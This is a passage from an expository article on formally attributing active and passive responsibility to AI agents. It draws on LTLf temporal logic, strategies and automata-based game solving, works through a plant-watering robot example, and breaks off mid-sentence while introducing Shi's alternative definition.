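# Attributing Responsibility to AI Agents with Temporal Logic and Automata

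## What it means to hold an agent responsible for an outcome

Responsibility attribution means determining which agent, if any, answers for an outcome, and in what sense. Philosophers and lawyers have long debated this question for people, and computer scientists now try to define responsibility precisely enough for a program to check. In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for building such a check into an artificial agent. After a harm, the agent can determine whether it or another agent should repair the damage. Before acting, it can avoid choices that would expose it to blame and sanctions.

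Existing attempts to define responsibility draw on game theory, logics of action and causal models, but they do not yet form a single theory. One line of work describes outcomes in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this never happens" or "this eventually happens". *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this approach so far.

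Both papers use the example of a robot that looks after a plant. Each day has two steps, morning and evening. In each step, the robot either waters the plant or leaves it alone, and it may or may not rain. Rain also waters the plant. Neither paper specifies how to count a step in which the robot waters the plant and it also rains. Here, such a step counts as two waterings, so the plant can be watered zero to four times a day.

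Suppose the robot never waters the plant, no rain falls, and the plant dies. Watering would have saved the plant in that weather, so De Giacomo and colleagues hold the robot responsible "at least in a minimal sense". Most of the formal work goes into defining that sense precisely.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

In the minimal, causal sense, being responsible for an outcome means having caused it. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of heavy rain, which can be responsible for a later growth of vegetation, though nobody would praise the rain for it. The current edition makes the same point about people. A young child can cause an outcome without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires. An adult who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch has caused it, but their blameworthiness is in doubt if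 they had no reason to expect an explosion.

Moral and legal responsibility require more than causation. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) use a classification that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. On their account, an actor is morally responsible for an outcome if it caused the outcome, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Blame also requires a failure to meet a moral duty or a standard of care. Similarly, a claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty covers.

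Each of these lists includes causation, which is why De Giacomo and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for both moral and legal responsibility. A necessary condition is mostly useful for ruling things out. If the robot did not help cause the plant's death, the inquiry into it can usually stop. Otherwise, the other items on the list still need to be checked.

The word "usually" is needed because the claim has exceptions. An employer can owe compensation for a wrong that an employee committed (lawyers call this vicarious liability), so the party who pays may not have caused the harm. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers the bombing of Dresden as a moral counterexample. The Allies sent far more bombers than they needed to destroy the city, and each pilot could plausibly say that his own bombs made no difference. Kutz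 would judge the pilots by their shared intentions rather than their individual causal contributions. Neither problem arises with a single robot and a single plant.

Porter and colleagues also assume that AI systems cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. No legal system recognises them as persons, and in the researchers' view they cannot choose to act otherwise. Causal responsibility requires neither legal personhood nor the ability to choose. If the robot was causally responsible, its behaviour is part of the explanation for the plant's death, but this does not establish which designer, owner or operator should answer for that behaviour.

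### Making an outcome happen and letting it happen

Causal responsibility comes in two forms, and both depend on strategies. A strategy is a rule that fixes a player's next move for every sequence of moves the other player may have made. For the robot, the other player is the weather. An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its strategy forced the outcome and the outcome was not inevitable. It is passively responsible if the outcome occurred and another strategy would have avoided it.

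A robot that waters a plant every morning ensures that the plant gets water at least once, whatever the weather. With a different strategy on a dry day, the plant would have had none, so the robot is actively responsible for the plant getting water. Active responsibility requires that the outcome was not inevitable, so that an agent gets no credit for things like the sunrise. The robot in the story of the dead plant did not guarantee that the plant would stay dry, since rain could have come at any time. It is passively responsible because it could have prevented that outcome but didn't.

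Under these definitions, an agent can be actively responsible for an outcome without being passively responsible for it. Suppose the robot waters the plant in the morning, and rain falls in the evening and would have fallen whatever the robot did. The robot is actively responsible for the plant getting water at least once, because its strategy guaranteed it. It is not passively responsible, because no strategy would have kept the plant dry in that weather. On a rainless day, the robot would be responsible in both ways.

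Some philosophers would object to calling mere letting "causal". An omission may be only an absence, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is hard to see how an absence causes anything. According to the same entry, though, a failure to act can still bear on responsibility if the outcome would not have occurred had the agent acted. Passive responsibility depends only on that condition, so it applies whether or not a failure to water is an event with effects of its own.

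Responsibility can also be judged before or after the events. Anticipation concerns the responsibility an agent could incur by a choice, while attribution concerns what it did incur once the events are known. Anticipating responsibility in this technical sense doesn't require the agent to think about it. At dawn, a robot whose strategy is never to water anticipates passive responsibility for the plant staying dry, because it might not rain all day and watering would then have helped. By nightfall the weather is known, and the robot is passively responsible if no rain fell. If it rained, the plant got water, so there is no responsibility to attribute.

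So an agent may anticipate responsibility that it never incurs. But if it anticipates no responsibility of a given kind under a strategy, it cannot incur that kind later by following the strategy, as long as the weather stays within what the model allows. This guarantee makes anticipation useful for choosing between strategies. For active responsibility, the judgments before and after the outcome are the same, because the definition already covers every possible course of the weather.

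### Could the agent have done otherwise?

Passive responsibility resembles the principle of alternative possibilities in moral philosophy, which holds that an agent is responsible for something only if it could have done otherwise. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution* (Karimian, 2025) traces passive responsibility to this principle and credits the principle to Harry Frankfurt, although Frankfurt's 1969 paper argued against it.

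For people, the principle raises the problem of determinism. If past events and the laws of nature fix every choice, it is unclear that anyone could ever have done otherwise. The problem seems especially serious for a robot running a fixed program. The formal definitions avoid it by using "could" in a weaker sense. The modeller lists the moves open to the robot, and the robot could have avoided an outcome if some strategy made of those moves avoids it. This does not require that the program, as written, might have produced different behaviour.

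This resembles a proposal some philosophers once made about people, that a person could have done otherwise if they would have done otherwise had they chosen to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the serious objection that someone with an overwhelming compulsion may pass this test and still seem unable to act differently. The objection has less force against a purely causal notion, which leaves open whether the robot deserves blame.

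A rival starting point puts the weight on what the agent guaranteed. It comes from STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that", which Nuel Belnap and his collaborators developed as a formal theory of action. STIT pictures time as a tree. At any moment many possible futures branch off, and an agent's choice cuts away some of them without selecting a single one, since other agents and chance still have their say. In the "deliberative" version that John Horty worked out with Belnap, an agent sees to it that something is the case when two conditions hold:

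- it is the case in every future that the agent's choice leaves open;
- it is not the case in at least one future that was open before the choice.

Watering the plant in the morning rules out every future in which it goes dry all day, and such futures were possible before the watering. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, and De Giacomo and colleagues both identify active responsibility with this deliberative notion.

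The two ideas can diverge, as they do in the case of the rainy evening. The robot saw to it that the plant got water, but given the weather, it could not have kept the plant dry. The temporal-logic work defines both ideas and does not choose between them.

Even within the STIT tradition, researchers disagree about how far an agent must have been able to avoid an outcome to be actively responsible for it. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) includes a form of active responsibility that requires the agent to have knowingly seen to the outcome and to have been able to knowingly prevent it. If preventing an outcome means guaranteeing its absence, the plant robot fails this test whenever rain is possible, because it can withhold its own water but can't stop the rain. De Giacomo and colleagues set a weaker condition, that some other strategy would leave the plant dry under some weather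 the model allows. This seems to fit the plant example better, since it would be odd to deny that the robot made sure the plant got water merely because rain might also have watered it.

STIT itself is still used, often for questions about obligation. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) applies it to cases such as doctors who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but do not know how, and should therefore be excused. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, use it for legal duties that persist over time.

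### From single actions to strategies

The distinction between active and passive responsibility, in the form used here, comes from Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*. They needed a theory of attribution to explain guilt, pride and moral disapproval, because these emotions all depend on whom a person holds responsible. They added knowledge to STIT and distinguished three stages: before an agent chooses, after it has chosen but before it knows what others chose, and after all the choices are public. They judged single actions, so in the plant example a day would have only one step.

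Parker and colleagues moved from actions to plans. A plan is a fixed list of actions, one for each step, and its outcomes can concern a whole course of events, such as two cars never colliding. They also introduced anticipation, which lets an agent choose between plans without knowing what the others will do. They then added a separate knowledge requirement to causation. For what they call agentive responsibility, an agent must have caused the outcome and also known that its actions would, or in some cases could, lead to it. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which they do not try to formalise because philosophers disagree too widely about its criteria.

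A plan cannot react to anything. With two steps, the plant robot has four plans, and none of them lets its evening action depend on whether the morning was wet or dry. De Giacomo and colleagues judge strategies, which can react. One example is "water in the evening only if the morning was dry." The robot has eight strategies, since it makes one choice for the morning, one for the evening after a wet morning, and one for the evening after a dry morning.

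Replacing plans with strategies makes judgment after the event harder. If both sides follow plans, the record of the day shows both plans in full. A record never shows a whole strategy, because it contains only the moves that circumstances called for. If the robot did nothing and no rain fell, the record does not show whether it would have rained had the robot watered. This matters more when the "environment" includes people or other machines that respond to what the agent does, as it may in such a model. Anyone judging from the record has to consider every environment strategy that fits it.

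The work on strategies also added a stricter form of passive responsibility. An agent bears it only if an alternative it did not choose would have avoided the outcome this time and would have done at least as well as its actual choice against every other possible behaviour of the environment. The agent therefore cannot use its uncertainty about the environment as an excuse. Karimian has since extended the strategic definitions to groups of agents and added a separate test of whose moves actually produced the outcome.

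### What goes into the check and what comes out

An algorithm for active responsibility, or for anticipated passive responsibility, takes three inputs: the outcome, the environment specification and the agent's strategy. The outcome is written as a formula in LTLf, a temporal logic for finite records, and the algorithm converts this formula into an automaton that reads records. The environment specification is a formula that the environment is assumed always to satisfy. Attributing passive responsibility after the event also requires the record of what happened.

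| Outcome | Assumption about rain | Robot's strategy | Record | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant gets water at least once | Rain is possible | Water in the morning only | Not needed | Actively responsible? | Yes |
| Plant gets water at least once | Rain is certain | Water in the morning only | Not needed | Actively responsible? | No |
| Plant never gets water | Rain is possible | Never water | Not needed | Actively responsible? | No |
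| Plant never gets water | Rain is possible | Never water | No watering, no rain | Passively responsible? | Yes |

The assumption about rain alone can determine whether a robot is responsible. A robot that waters the plant in the morning is actively responsible for the plant getting water if rain is possible but not certain. If rain is certain, the robot is not actively responsible, even though it behaves the same way. Whoever writes the environment specification therefore has considerable influence over the result.

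The check needs the robot's strategy, or decision rule, as well as its log, because different strategies can produce the same log. For example, a log might show that the robot watered in the morning, no rain fell, and the robot did nothing in the evening. A robot that would have watered again if it had rained could produce this log, and so could one that would not have.

The inputs don't include the probability of rain, the robot's duties, or whether the outcome was good or bad. The same procedure can assign credit for a living plant and responsibility for a dead one. In both cases, the answer is yes or no.

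## Writing outcomes as temporal formulas and turning them into automata

A program cannot check the English sentence "The plant gets exactly one watering" until someone writes it as a formula. Writing the formula also requires defining what "next" and "later" mean when the record ends. The work on responsibility uses LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi formulated it in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013).

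### Formulas over a record that ends

A trace is a finite, non-empty sequence of steps. Each step lists the basic facts, called atoms, that are true at that point. The plant example uses two atoms, w for "the robot waters" and r for "it rains". A step can therefore take four forms, and a two-step day can take sixteen.

LTLf formulas combine atoms with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), plus a handful of operators about time. With steps numbered from 0, the operators mean the following at step i:

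- Next, ○p: step i is not the last step, and p holds at step i+1.
- Weak next, ●p: step i is the last step, or p holds at step i+1.
- Until, p U q: q holds at step i or some later step of the trace, and p holds at every step from i up to that point.
- Eventually, ◇p: p holds at step i or at some later step.
- Always, □p: p holds at step i and at every later step.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Next and until are the basic temporal operators, and the other three are abbreviations: ●p stands for ¬○¬p, ◇p for "true U p", and □p for ¬◇¬p.

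The older logic LTL has the same syntax but describes infinite runs, in which every step has a successor, so "not next p" and "next not p" mean the same thing. On a finite trace they differ at the last step. In the evening, the last step of the example, "next it rains" and "next it does not rain" are both false because there is no next step, so "not next it rains" is true. Modellers use weak next when they want the end of the trace to count as success. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, distinguishes the two operators for this reason.

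The ending also changes the meaning of formulas that don't use "next". On an infinite run, □◇w means that the robot waters the plant infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, both □◇w and ◇□w mean only that the robot waters the plant at the last step. Someone who copied "always eventually watered" from a textbook on infinite runs would therefore only require the robot to water the plant in the evening, when the trace ends.

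"Watered exactly once" takes a little more work, because rain and the robot can both water the plant in the same step. Let *none* abbreviate ¬w ∧ ¬r, and let *one* abbreviate (w ∧ ¬r) ∨ (¬w ∧ r). The formula is then:

none U (one ∧ ●□none)

In words, nothing waters the plant until a step in which exactly one source does, and nothing waters it after that. The weak next is necessary because, with ○ in its place, the formula would reject a day whose only watering came in the evening, which has no step after it.

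Mistakes of this kind are common even among specialists. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tested students and researchers on such translations, with prompts such as "Red is on exactly once". At a symposium on finite-trace logics, 24 people responded, eleven of whom said they knew LTLf specifically. About a third of the formulas they wrote were wrong, as were about a fifth of their answers on whether equations carry over from LTL to LTLf. Some of them had only 15 minutes, but students with a homework deadline still got between a fifth and a quarter of their formulas wrong. An algorithm for responsibility gives an exact answer about whatever formula it receives, so an error in the formula carries over to the verdict.

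### Strategies, plays and the agent's right to stop

A formula doesn't show who made its atoms true, so the modeller divides them into two sets. The robot controls w and the weather controls r. In each step, the robot sets w first, and then the weather sets r.

As before, a strategy fixes a player's next move for every sequence of moves by the other player. The robot chooses its first move before seeing any weather. The environment's move can depend on the one the robot has just made, so the model allows rain that falls only if the robot has just watered.

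In a two-step day, the robot has eight strategies. The environment has 64, because a strategy must specify its response to each of the robot's two possible morning moves and to each of the robot's four possible sequences of morning and evening moves. One strategy from each side determines a single trace, called their play. The 512 pairs of strategies produce only 16 different traces.

An agent's strategy is winning for a goal if it achieves the goal against every environment strategy that the model allows, and weak if it achieves the goal against at least one. Dominant and best-effort strategies, which passive responsibility requires, lie between these two.

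The strategy must have a finite description before an algorithm can use it. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* describes it with a terminating transducer, a finite machine with an output attached to each state, following *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023). Consider the strategy "do nothing in the morning, and water in the evening only if the morning was dry". Its transducer starts in a state with the output "do nothing". A dry morning moves it to a state with the output "water", and a rainy morning moves it to a second state with the output "do nothing". After the evening it enters a terminating state. An algorithm can quickly convert the transducer into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces the strategy could produce.

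*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* also assumes that every agent strategy eventually stops, and the terminating state reflects this. The agent chooses when to stop, and the environment cannot end the trace or prolong it.

This causes a problem in the plant example. Suppose the robot waters the plant in the morning, no rain falls, and the robot stops there. The trace has one step and one watering, so it satisfies "watered exactly once". If it rains that evening, the plant gets a second watering, but the robot still counts as successful because it ended the trace before the rain.

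The day must therefore have exactly two steps. LTLf can express this as ○¬○true, meaning that there is a next step and it is the last. If this condition were added to the outcome, the robot could still avoid the outcome by stopping early, because the opposite of "exactly one watering in a two-step day" includes every shorter day. It is safer to restrict the strategies, so from here on the robot may use only those that stop after exactly two steps, which are the eight already counted.

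With that restriction, none of the eight is winning for "exactly once" if rain is possible at any time. When the plant has had no water by evening, watering fails if it rains, and doing nothing fails if it stays dry. When the plant has already been watered once, evening rain adds a second watering whatever the robot does. Six of the eight are weak. The other two water in the morning and again after a dry morning, so the plant gets at least two waterings in any weather.

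### What the environment specification may assume

A modeller who knows something about the weather writes it down as an environment specification, E. The checks then consider only the environment strategies that enforce E, meaning that E holds on every prefix of the trace, whatever the agent does. E must hold on every prefix because, in the general framework, the agent might stop after any step.

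For example, ●□¬r states that it never rains after the morning. Because ● is the weak next, the formula holds after the first step. Assuming it leaves four of the 64 environment strategies. The robot then does have a winning strategy for "exactly once", the one in the transducer above. None of its other seven strategies wins, because morning rain could ruin any strategy that waters in the morning.

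The formula r ∨ ●r expresses "it will certainly rain today" as intended, with rain in the morning or else in the evening, and leaves 25 environment strategies. The more obvious formula is ◇r, but the prefix condition requires it to hold on the one-step prefix too, so it forces rain in the morning and leaves only 16. The choice between the two formulas could change the verdict.

Some formulas cannot serve as environment specifications. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a formula requiring the agent to eventually perform some action. In the plant example this would be ◇w, and no weather can make the robot water. No environment strategy enforces ◇w, so every agent strategy vacuously succeeds against all those that do, for any goal. A robot that never waters would count as winning for the goal of a healthy plant. Requiring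 that the environment be able to enforce E rules out this vacuous success. It also prevents the modeller from putting the length of the day into E, since the robot decides when to stop.

A related mistake is to treat E as the "if" part of an implication and ask the agent to guarantee "if E, then the goal". *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) points out that a system able to make the assumption false can satisfy this implication without achieving the goal. A similar problem arises if the formula r → ●w, "if it rains in the morning, the robot waters in the evening", is used as an environment specification. The environment can enforce it only by keeping the morning dry, because after morning rain the robot could refuse to water. The specification therefore amounts to "the morning is dry", and under it every robot strategy wins for the goal of a dry morning.

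The implication gives different results. A robot that always waters in the evening does not guarantee "if E, then a dry morning", because a day with morning rain and evening watering satisfies E but has a wet morning. A robot that never waters does guarantee the implication, because it makes E false on any day with morning rain. Aminof and colleagues prove that the two questions always have the same answer when asked about whether some successful strategy exists, so a designer can use the implication to find one. The answers can differ for a particular strategy, however, and responsibility concerns the strategy an agent used.

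### From the formula to an automaton

An automaton reads a trace one step at a time and moves between a finite number of states. It accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. The translation from LTLf tracks which parts of the formula the rest of the trace has to satisfy.

De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, give an algorithm for building an automaton in which each state is a set of such pending subformulas. Reading a step replaces the current set with a new one. The automaton branches when there is a choice, such as whether to complete an "until" now or leave it for later. It is therefore nondeterministic (an NFA), and it accepts if at least one branch succeeds. A formula with n subformulas has at most 2ⁿ such sets, so the NFA is at most exponentially larger than the formula. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) describes the same construction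 in two stages. A linear-time translation first produces an alternating automaton, which can require several branches to succeed together, and a subset construction then turns that into an NFA.

In a deterministic automaton (a DFA), each step leads to only one state. The standard way to build one from an NFA is to let each DFA state stand for the set of NFA states that the branches might currently occupy. This adds a second exponential to the bound on the number of states. With five subformulas, the NFA has at most 32 states and the DFA at most about 4.3 billion.

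The formula for "exactly once" comes nowhere near these limits. Before any watering, the whole formula is pending. A step with no water leaves it pending, and a step with a single watering leaves only □none. If the plant gets any more water after that, or gets two waterings at once, nothing later can repair the failure. This gives three states, which simply count waterings:

| Waterings so far | Neither robot nor rain | Robot or rain, not both | Both |
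|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |
| 1 (accepting) | 1 | 2 or more | 2 or more |
| 2 or more | 2 or more | 2 or more | 2 or more |

A dry morning without watering, followed by an evening in which only the robot waters, takes the automaton from 0 to 0 to 1, and it accepts. Morning rain followed by evening watering takes it from 0 to 1 to "2 or more", and it rejects. It also rejects a trace that ends at 0, because the watering that the "until" requires hasn't happened. Making 0 and "2 or more" the accepting states instead of 1 gives a DFA for the opposite outcome.

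Other short formulas do produce very large DFAs, such as one for "it rained exactly ten steps before the end". An NFA with 12 states can recognize this by guessing, at some rainy step, that ten more steps will follow, and then counting them. A DFA cannot guess when the trace will end, so it has to track which of the last eleven steps were rainy, which takes 2,048 states. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) report in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* that the full doubly exponential growth is rare in practice.

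Whether a formula refers to the past or the future also affects the size of its DFA. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) studies formulas that refer backwards from the end of a trace, such as "there has been exactly one watering so far". These have the same expressive power as LTLf but need exponentially smaller DFAs. Converting an existing LTLf formula into this form takes a lot of computation, so the modeller benefits only by writing the outcome that way from the start.

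Automata can also check outcomes that LTLf cannot express, such as "the record has an even number of steps", which needs an automaton with only two states. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed a richer logic, LDLf, that can express such outcomes and requires essentially no more computation. LTLf is enough for the plant example.

### Solving the game

A DFA checks whether a finished trace satisfies the outcome. To find out what the agent could guarantee, an algorithm treats the DFA as a game between the agent and the environment. The current state is the position, and in each step the agent picks values for its atoms and the environment picks values for the rest. The agent wins if it stops in an accepting state. The automaton must be deterministic because a player has to choose each move without relying on a guess about what the other side will do later.

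The positions from which the agent can force a win make up its winning region. The algorithm finds them by working backwards. It begins with the accepting states and adds every state from which some agent move leads into the current set whatever the environment does. It repeats this until nothing new appears. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, write the computation as follows, where F is the set of accepting states, Y ranges over agent moves, X ranges over environment moves, and δ(q, (X, Y)) is the state that follows q:

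Win₀ = F

Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ ∪ {q : there is a Y such that, for every X, δ(q, (X, Y)) is in Winᵢ}

Each round that changes the set adds at least one state, so the process must end. It ends at a fixpoint, a set that another round would leave unchanged. The agent has a winning strategy exactly when this set contains the starting state. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* gives a running time linear in the number of states once the DFA exists, but building the DFA takes more computation.

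Running this on the three-state counter would bring back the problem of stopping early, because the robot could win by reaching 1 in the morning. The game for a two-step day therefore also has to track how many steps have passed. It has seven positions: the start, three after the morning and three after the evening. Only the position "evening over, one watering" is accepting.

Under the assumption that evenings are dry, the computation goes like this:

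1. Win₀ contains only "evening over, one watering".
2. Win₁ adds "morning over, no watering", because the robot can now water, and "morning over, one watering", because it can now do nothing.
3. Win₂ adds the start. If the robot does nothing in the morning, a dry morning leads to the first of those positions and a rainy one to the second.
4. The next round adds nothing. "Morning over, two or more waterings" stays outside, as do the two failed endings.

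The moves that justified each addition make up the winning strategy, which is to do nothing in the morning and then water only if it was dry. If evening rain is possible, the first round adds no positions, so the winning region contains only the accepting position. Every position in these games is winning for one side or the other, so from any position outside the region, the environment has a strategy that prevents the agent from succeeding.

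Replacing "for every X" with "for some X" gives the weakly winning region, the positions from which the agent could still succeed if the environment's moves are favorable. When rain is possible at any time, this region includes the start, so the robot might achieve exactly one watering but cannot guarantee it.

The game uses a separate DFA for the environment specification E. The algorithm first finds the states from which the environment can keep E true on every later prefix, whatever the agent does, and removes the transitions that lead out of this set. For r → ●w, morning rain leads to a state in which the robot could break the formula by not watering, so the algorithm removes that transition. This also rules out the day with morning rain and evening watering, although that day satisfies the formula. The algorithm then combines the remaining DFA with the DFA for the outcome in a product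 automaton, which runs both on the same trace. In the product, "for every X" ranges only over the weather that some permitted environment strategy could produce.

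## Active responsibility: forcing an outcome that was avoidable

Active responsibility combines a condition on the agent's strategy with a condition on what else could have happened. Let φ be the outcome, E the environment specification and σ the agent's strategy, and let Play(σ, τ) be the trace that results when the environment uses strategy τ. According to *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, the agent is actively responsible for φ if both of the following hold:

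1. Play(σ, τ) satisfies φ for every environment strategy τ that enforces E.
2. There are an agent strategy σ′ and an environment strategy τ′ that enforces E such that Play(σ′, τ′) does not satisfy φ.

The first condition covers all the weather the model allows, including weather that never came. In the second, both strategies can change at once, so the alternative σ′ only has to avoid the outcome in one permitted kind of weather, which need not be the actual weather that day. The second condition doesn't depend on σ, so if it fails, the agent is not actively responsible under any strategy.

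The first condition defines a winning strategy for φ, and the second requires that a weak strategy for ¬φ exist. The agent is therefore actively responsible for φ exactly when σ is winning for φ under E and a weak strategy for ¬φ under E exists. This theorem follows directly from the definitions, but it splits one question into two simpler ones, each of which an algorithm can answer by searching an automaton.

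### Inevitable outcomes

The second condition excludes whatever was bound to happen, such as "1 + 1 = 2", the example given in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023). The basic operator of STIT logic, unlike the deliberative one, has no such condition. Under the basic operator, every agent therefore sees to every logical truth, as *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) observes.

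Rewording the outcome can get around this exclusion. Suppose rain is certain and the robot waters only in the morning. The robot is not actively responsible for "the plant gets water". But it is actively responsible for "the plant gets water and the robot does nothing in the evening", because it guaranteed that outcome and could have prevented it by watering in the evening.

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* uses the same trick in a proof. It adds "and the agent does not do y" to an outcome, where y is a new, irrelevant action. The agent can then avoid the outcome by doing y, so only the first condition remains to be checked. Outcomes for such a system should therefore leave out details that the agent trivially controls.

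### Two searches for a violation

The algorithm for the first condition, CheckWin, looks for a counterexample. As De Giacomo and colleagues note, a strategy is winning for φ exactly when it is not weak for ¬φ, so a single trace that follows the strategy and violates φ settles the matter. The steps are:

1. Build an NFA for ¬φ, a DFA for E, and a DFA that accepts the traces σ could produce.
2. Restrict the DFA for E to the states from which the environment can keep E true.
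3. Combine the three automata in a product and look for a path from the start to an accepting state.

Any such path gives a trace that violates φ, follows σ and is possible under E, so σ is not winning. If no such path exists, σ is winning.

ExistsWeak, the algorithm for the second condition, builds only the NFA for ¬φ and the restricted DFA for E, leaving out the strategy's automaton. It then searches their product for a path. If it finds one, some strategy could have avoided φ.

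Both algorithms therefore search for a trace that violates the outcome. The agent is actively responsible if such a trace exists but the agent's strategy cannot produce one.

An NFA is enough for ¬φ because one successful branch proves that a violation is possible. The automaton for E must be deterministic because step 2 involves solving a game, so E is the input that takes the most computation. Parker and colleagues outline a similar pair of checks for fixed plans, which an ordinary planning program could run. The planner first looks for a joint plan that avoids the outcome, then tests whether the agent's own actions are enough to guarantee the outcome.

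### The plant cases step by step

The outcome "the plant gets water at least once" is written ◇(w ∨ r). Its negation is □none, and the automaton for □none accepts a trace as long as nothing waters the plant. If it may rain at any time, E is "true" and rules nothing out.

Suppose the robot waters only in the morning. Its strategy can produce four traces, one for each combination of morning and evening weather. All four begin with a watering, which the automaton for □none rejects at the first step. CheckWin finds no path, so the strategy is winning. ExistsWeak also considers other strategies and finds a dry day on which the robot does nothing. The robot is therefore actively responsible for the plant getting water.

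If the robot never waters, CheckWin finds the same dry day, which the robot's strategy can now produce. The strategy is therefore not winning, so we don't need to run ExistsWeak.

Now suppose that rain is certain, written r ∨ ●r, and the robot again waters only in the morning. The strategy is still winning, since ruling out some of the weather cannot turn a winning strategy into a losing one. ExistsWeak requires a day on which nothing waters the plant. No such day exists, because under E a dry morning is always followed by rain in the evening. The robot is therefore not actively responsible.

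This last result depends on the day having exactly two steps. ExistsWeak has no strategy in its product to fix the length of the trace, so it could return a one-step trace in which the morning is dry and the robot does nothing and then stops. That trace satisfies r ∨ ●r, because the weak next is true at the last step. The robot would count as actively responsible even though rain was certain. The fix is to require the trace that ExistsWeak searches for to satisfy ○¬○true as well, which holds only when the day has exactly two steps.

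The table gives these three cases and three more.

| Outcome | Rain | Robot's strategy | Violation under this strategy | Violation under some strategy | Actively responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one watering | Possible | Water in the morning only | None | Dry day, robot does nothing | Yes |
| At least one watering | Possible | Never water | Dry day | Dry day, robot does nothing | No |
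| At least one watering | Certain | Water in the morning only | None | None | No |
| No watering | Impossible | Never water | None | Robot waters in the morning | Yes |
| Exactly one watering | Possible in the morning only | Water in the evening if the morning was dry | None | Robot waters twice | Yes |
| Any number except one | Possible | Water in the morning, and again if it was dry | None | Dry day, robot waters once | Yes |

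The fourth case shows that an agent can be actively responsible for an outcome by doing nothing. Parker and colleagues give a similar example in which two cars wait at a junction and neither ever moves. The first car is actively responsible for its own failure to cross, because staying put guarantees that failure whatever the other car does. "Active" therefore means that the agent guaranteed the outcome, whether or not it moved.

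The last two cases have a harder goal, which is exactly one watering. No strategy guarantees this when it may rain at any time, so the robot cannot be actively responsible for success, though it can still be actively responsible for failure, as the last case shows.

### Why the environment's automaton needs restricting

CheckWin and ExistsWeak search for traces, but the definition is about strategies. A trace can satisfy E even if no environment strategy that enforces E can produce it, so without the restriction in step 2, the algorithms could give the wrong verdict.

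Consider again the specification r → ●w, "if it rains in the morning, the robot waters in the evening", which the environment can enforce only by keeping the morning dry. Let the outcome be "the morning is dry", and suppose that the robot never waters. Without the restriction, the checks would go as follows:

- CheckWin looks for a day with morning rain and no watering that satisfies E. There isn't one, so the strategy passes as winning.
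- ExistsWeak looks for any day with morning rain that satisfies E. It finds one on which the robot waters in the evening, so the dry morning passes as avoidable.

Without the restriction, the robot would count as actively responsible for the dry morning, as if it had kept the rain away by refusing to water. With the restriction, the transition for morning rain disappears and ExistsWeak finds nothing. A dry morning is inevitable under this specification, so nobody is responsible for it. Aminof and colleagues give a one-step example with the same structure, in which the environment moves first and can enforce "if y, then x" only by keeping y false.

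*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) finds the states to keep by solving a game in which the agent tries to make E false. These states are the environment's winning region.

After the restriction, every remaining trace comes from some permitted environment strategy. The environment can follow the trace for as long as the agent does. If the agent departs from it, the environment is still in its winning region and can switch to moves that keep E true. Therefore, one bad trace is enough to show that a strategy is not winning, and CheckWin can examine the four traces of a robot's strategy instead of playing it against all 64 environment strategies.

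### The same verdict before and after the day

Neither condition depends on what happened on a particular day, so one definition covers both anticipation and attribution. If the answer at dawn is yes, the outcome will also occur, provided the weather satisfies E.

Two robots with the same record can get different verdicts because the verdict depends on the strategy. Suppose it rains in the morning and both robots do nothing all day. The first robot's strategy is never to water the plant, while the second's is to water it in the evening if the morning was dry. Only the second is actively responsible for the plant getting water, even though neither robot watered it, because only the second's strategy guaranteed that outcome.

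Shi objects to such verdicts with an example about clemency for prisoners. A board can deny a petition, or it can recommend clemency and leave the decision to the governor. Suppose the governor intends to refuse, but the board denies the petition first. The governor's strategy guaranteed that the prisoner would stay in prison, and a different pair of strategies would have freed the prisoner. The governor therefore meets both conditions without having made a decision. Shi calls this an accusation of "thoughtcrime" and points out that criminal law commonly requires a guilty act. The verdict also poses a practical problem, because only the governor can tell what he would have done.

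The practical problem is smaller for a robot, because its program can be inspected, and Shi accepts that the strategies of pre-programmed agents may be observable. The thoughtcrime objection still applies, and it seems most serious when the question is who brought about a particular event. But a buyer choosing between the two robots would reasonably care that one of them guarantees a watered plant, even if it rains on the first morning.

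Shi's own definition looks at the moves actually made. An agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it meets two requirements:

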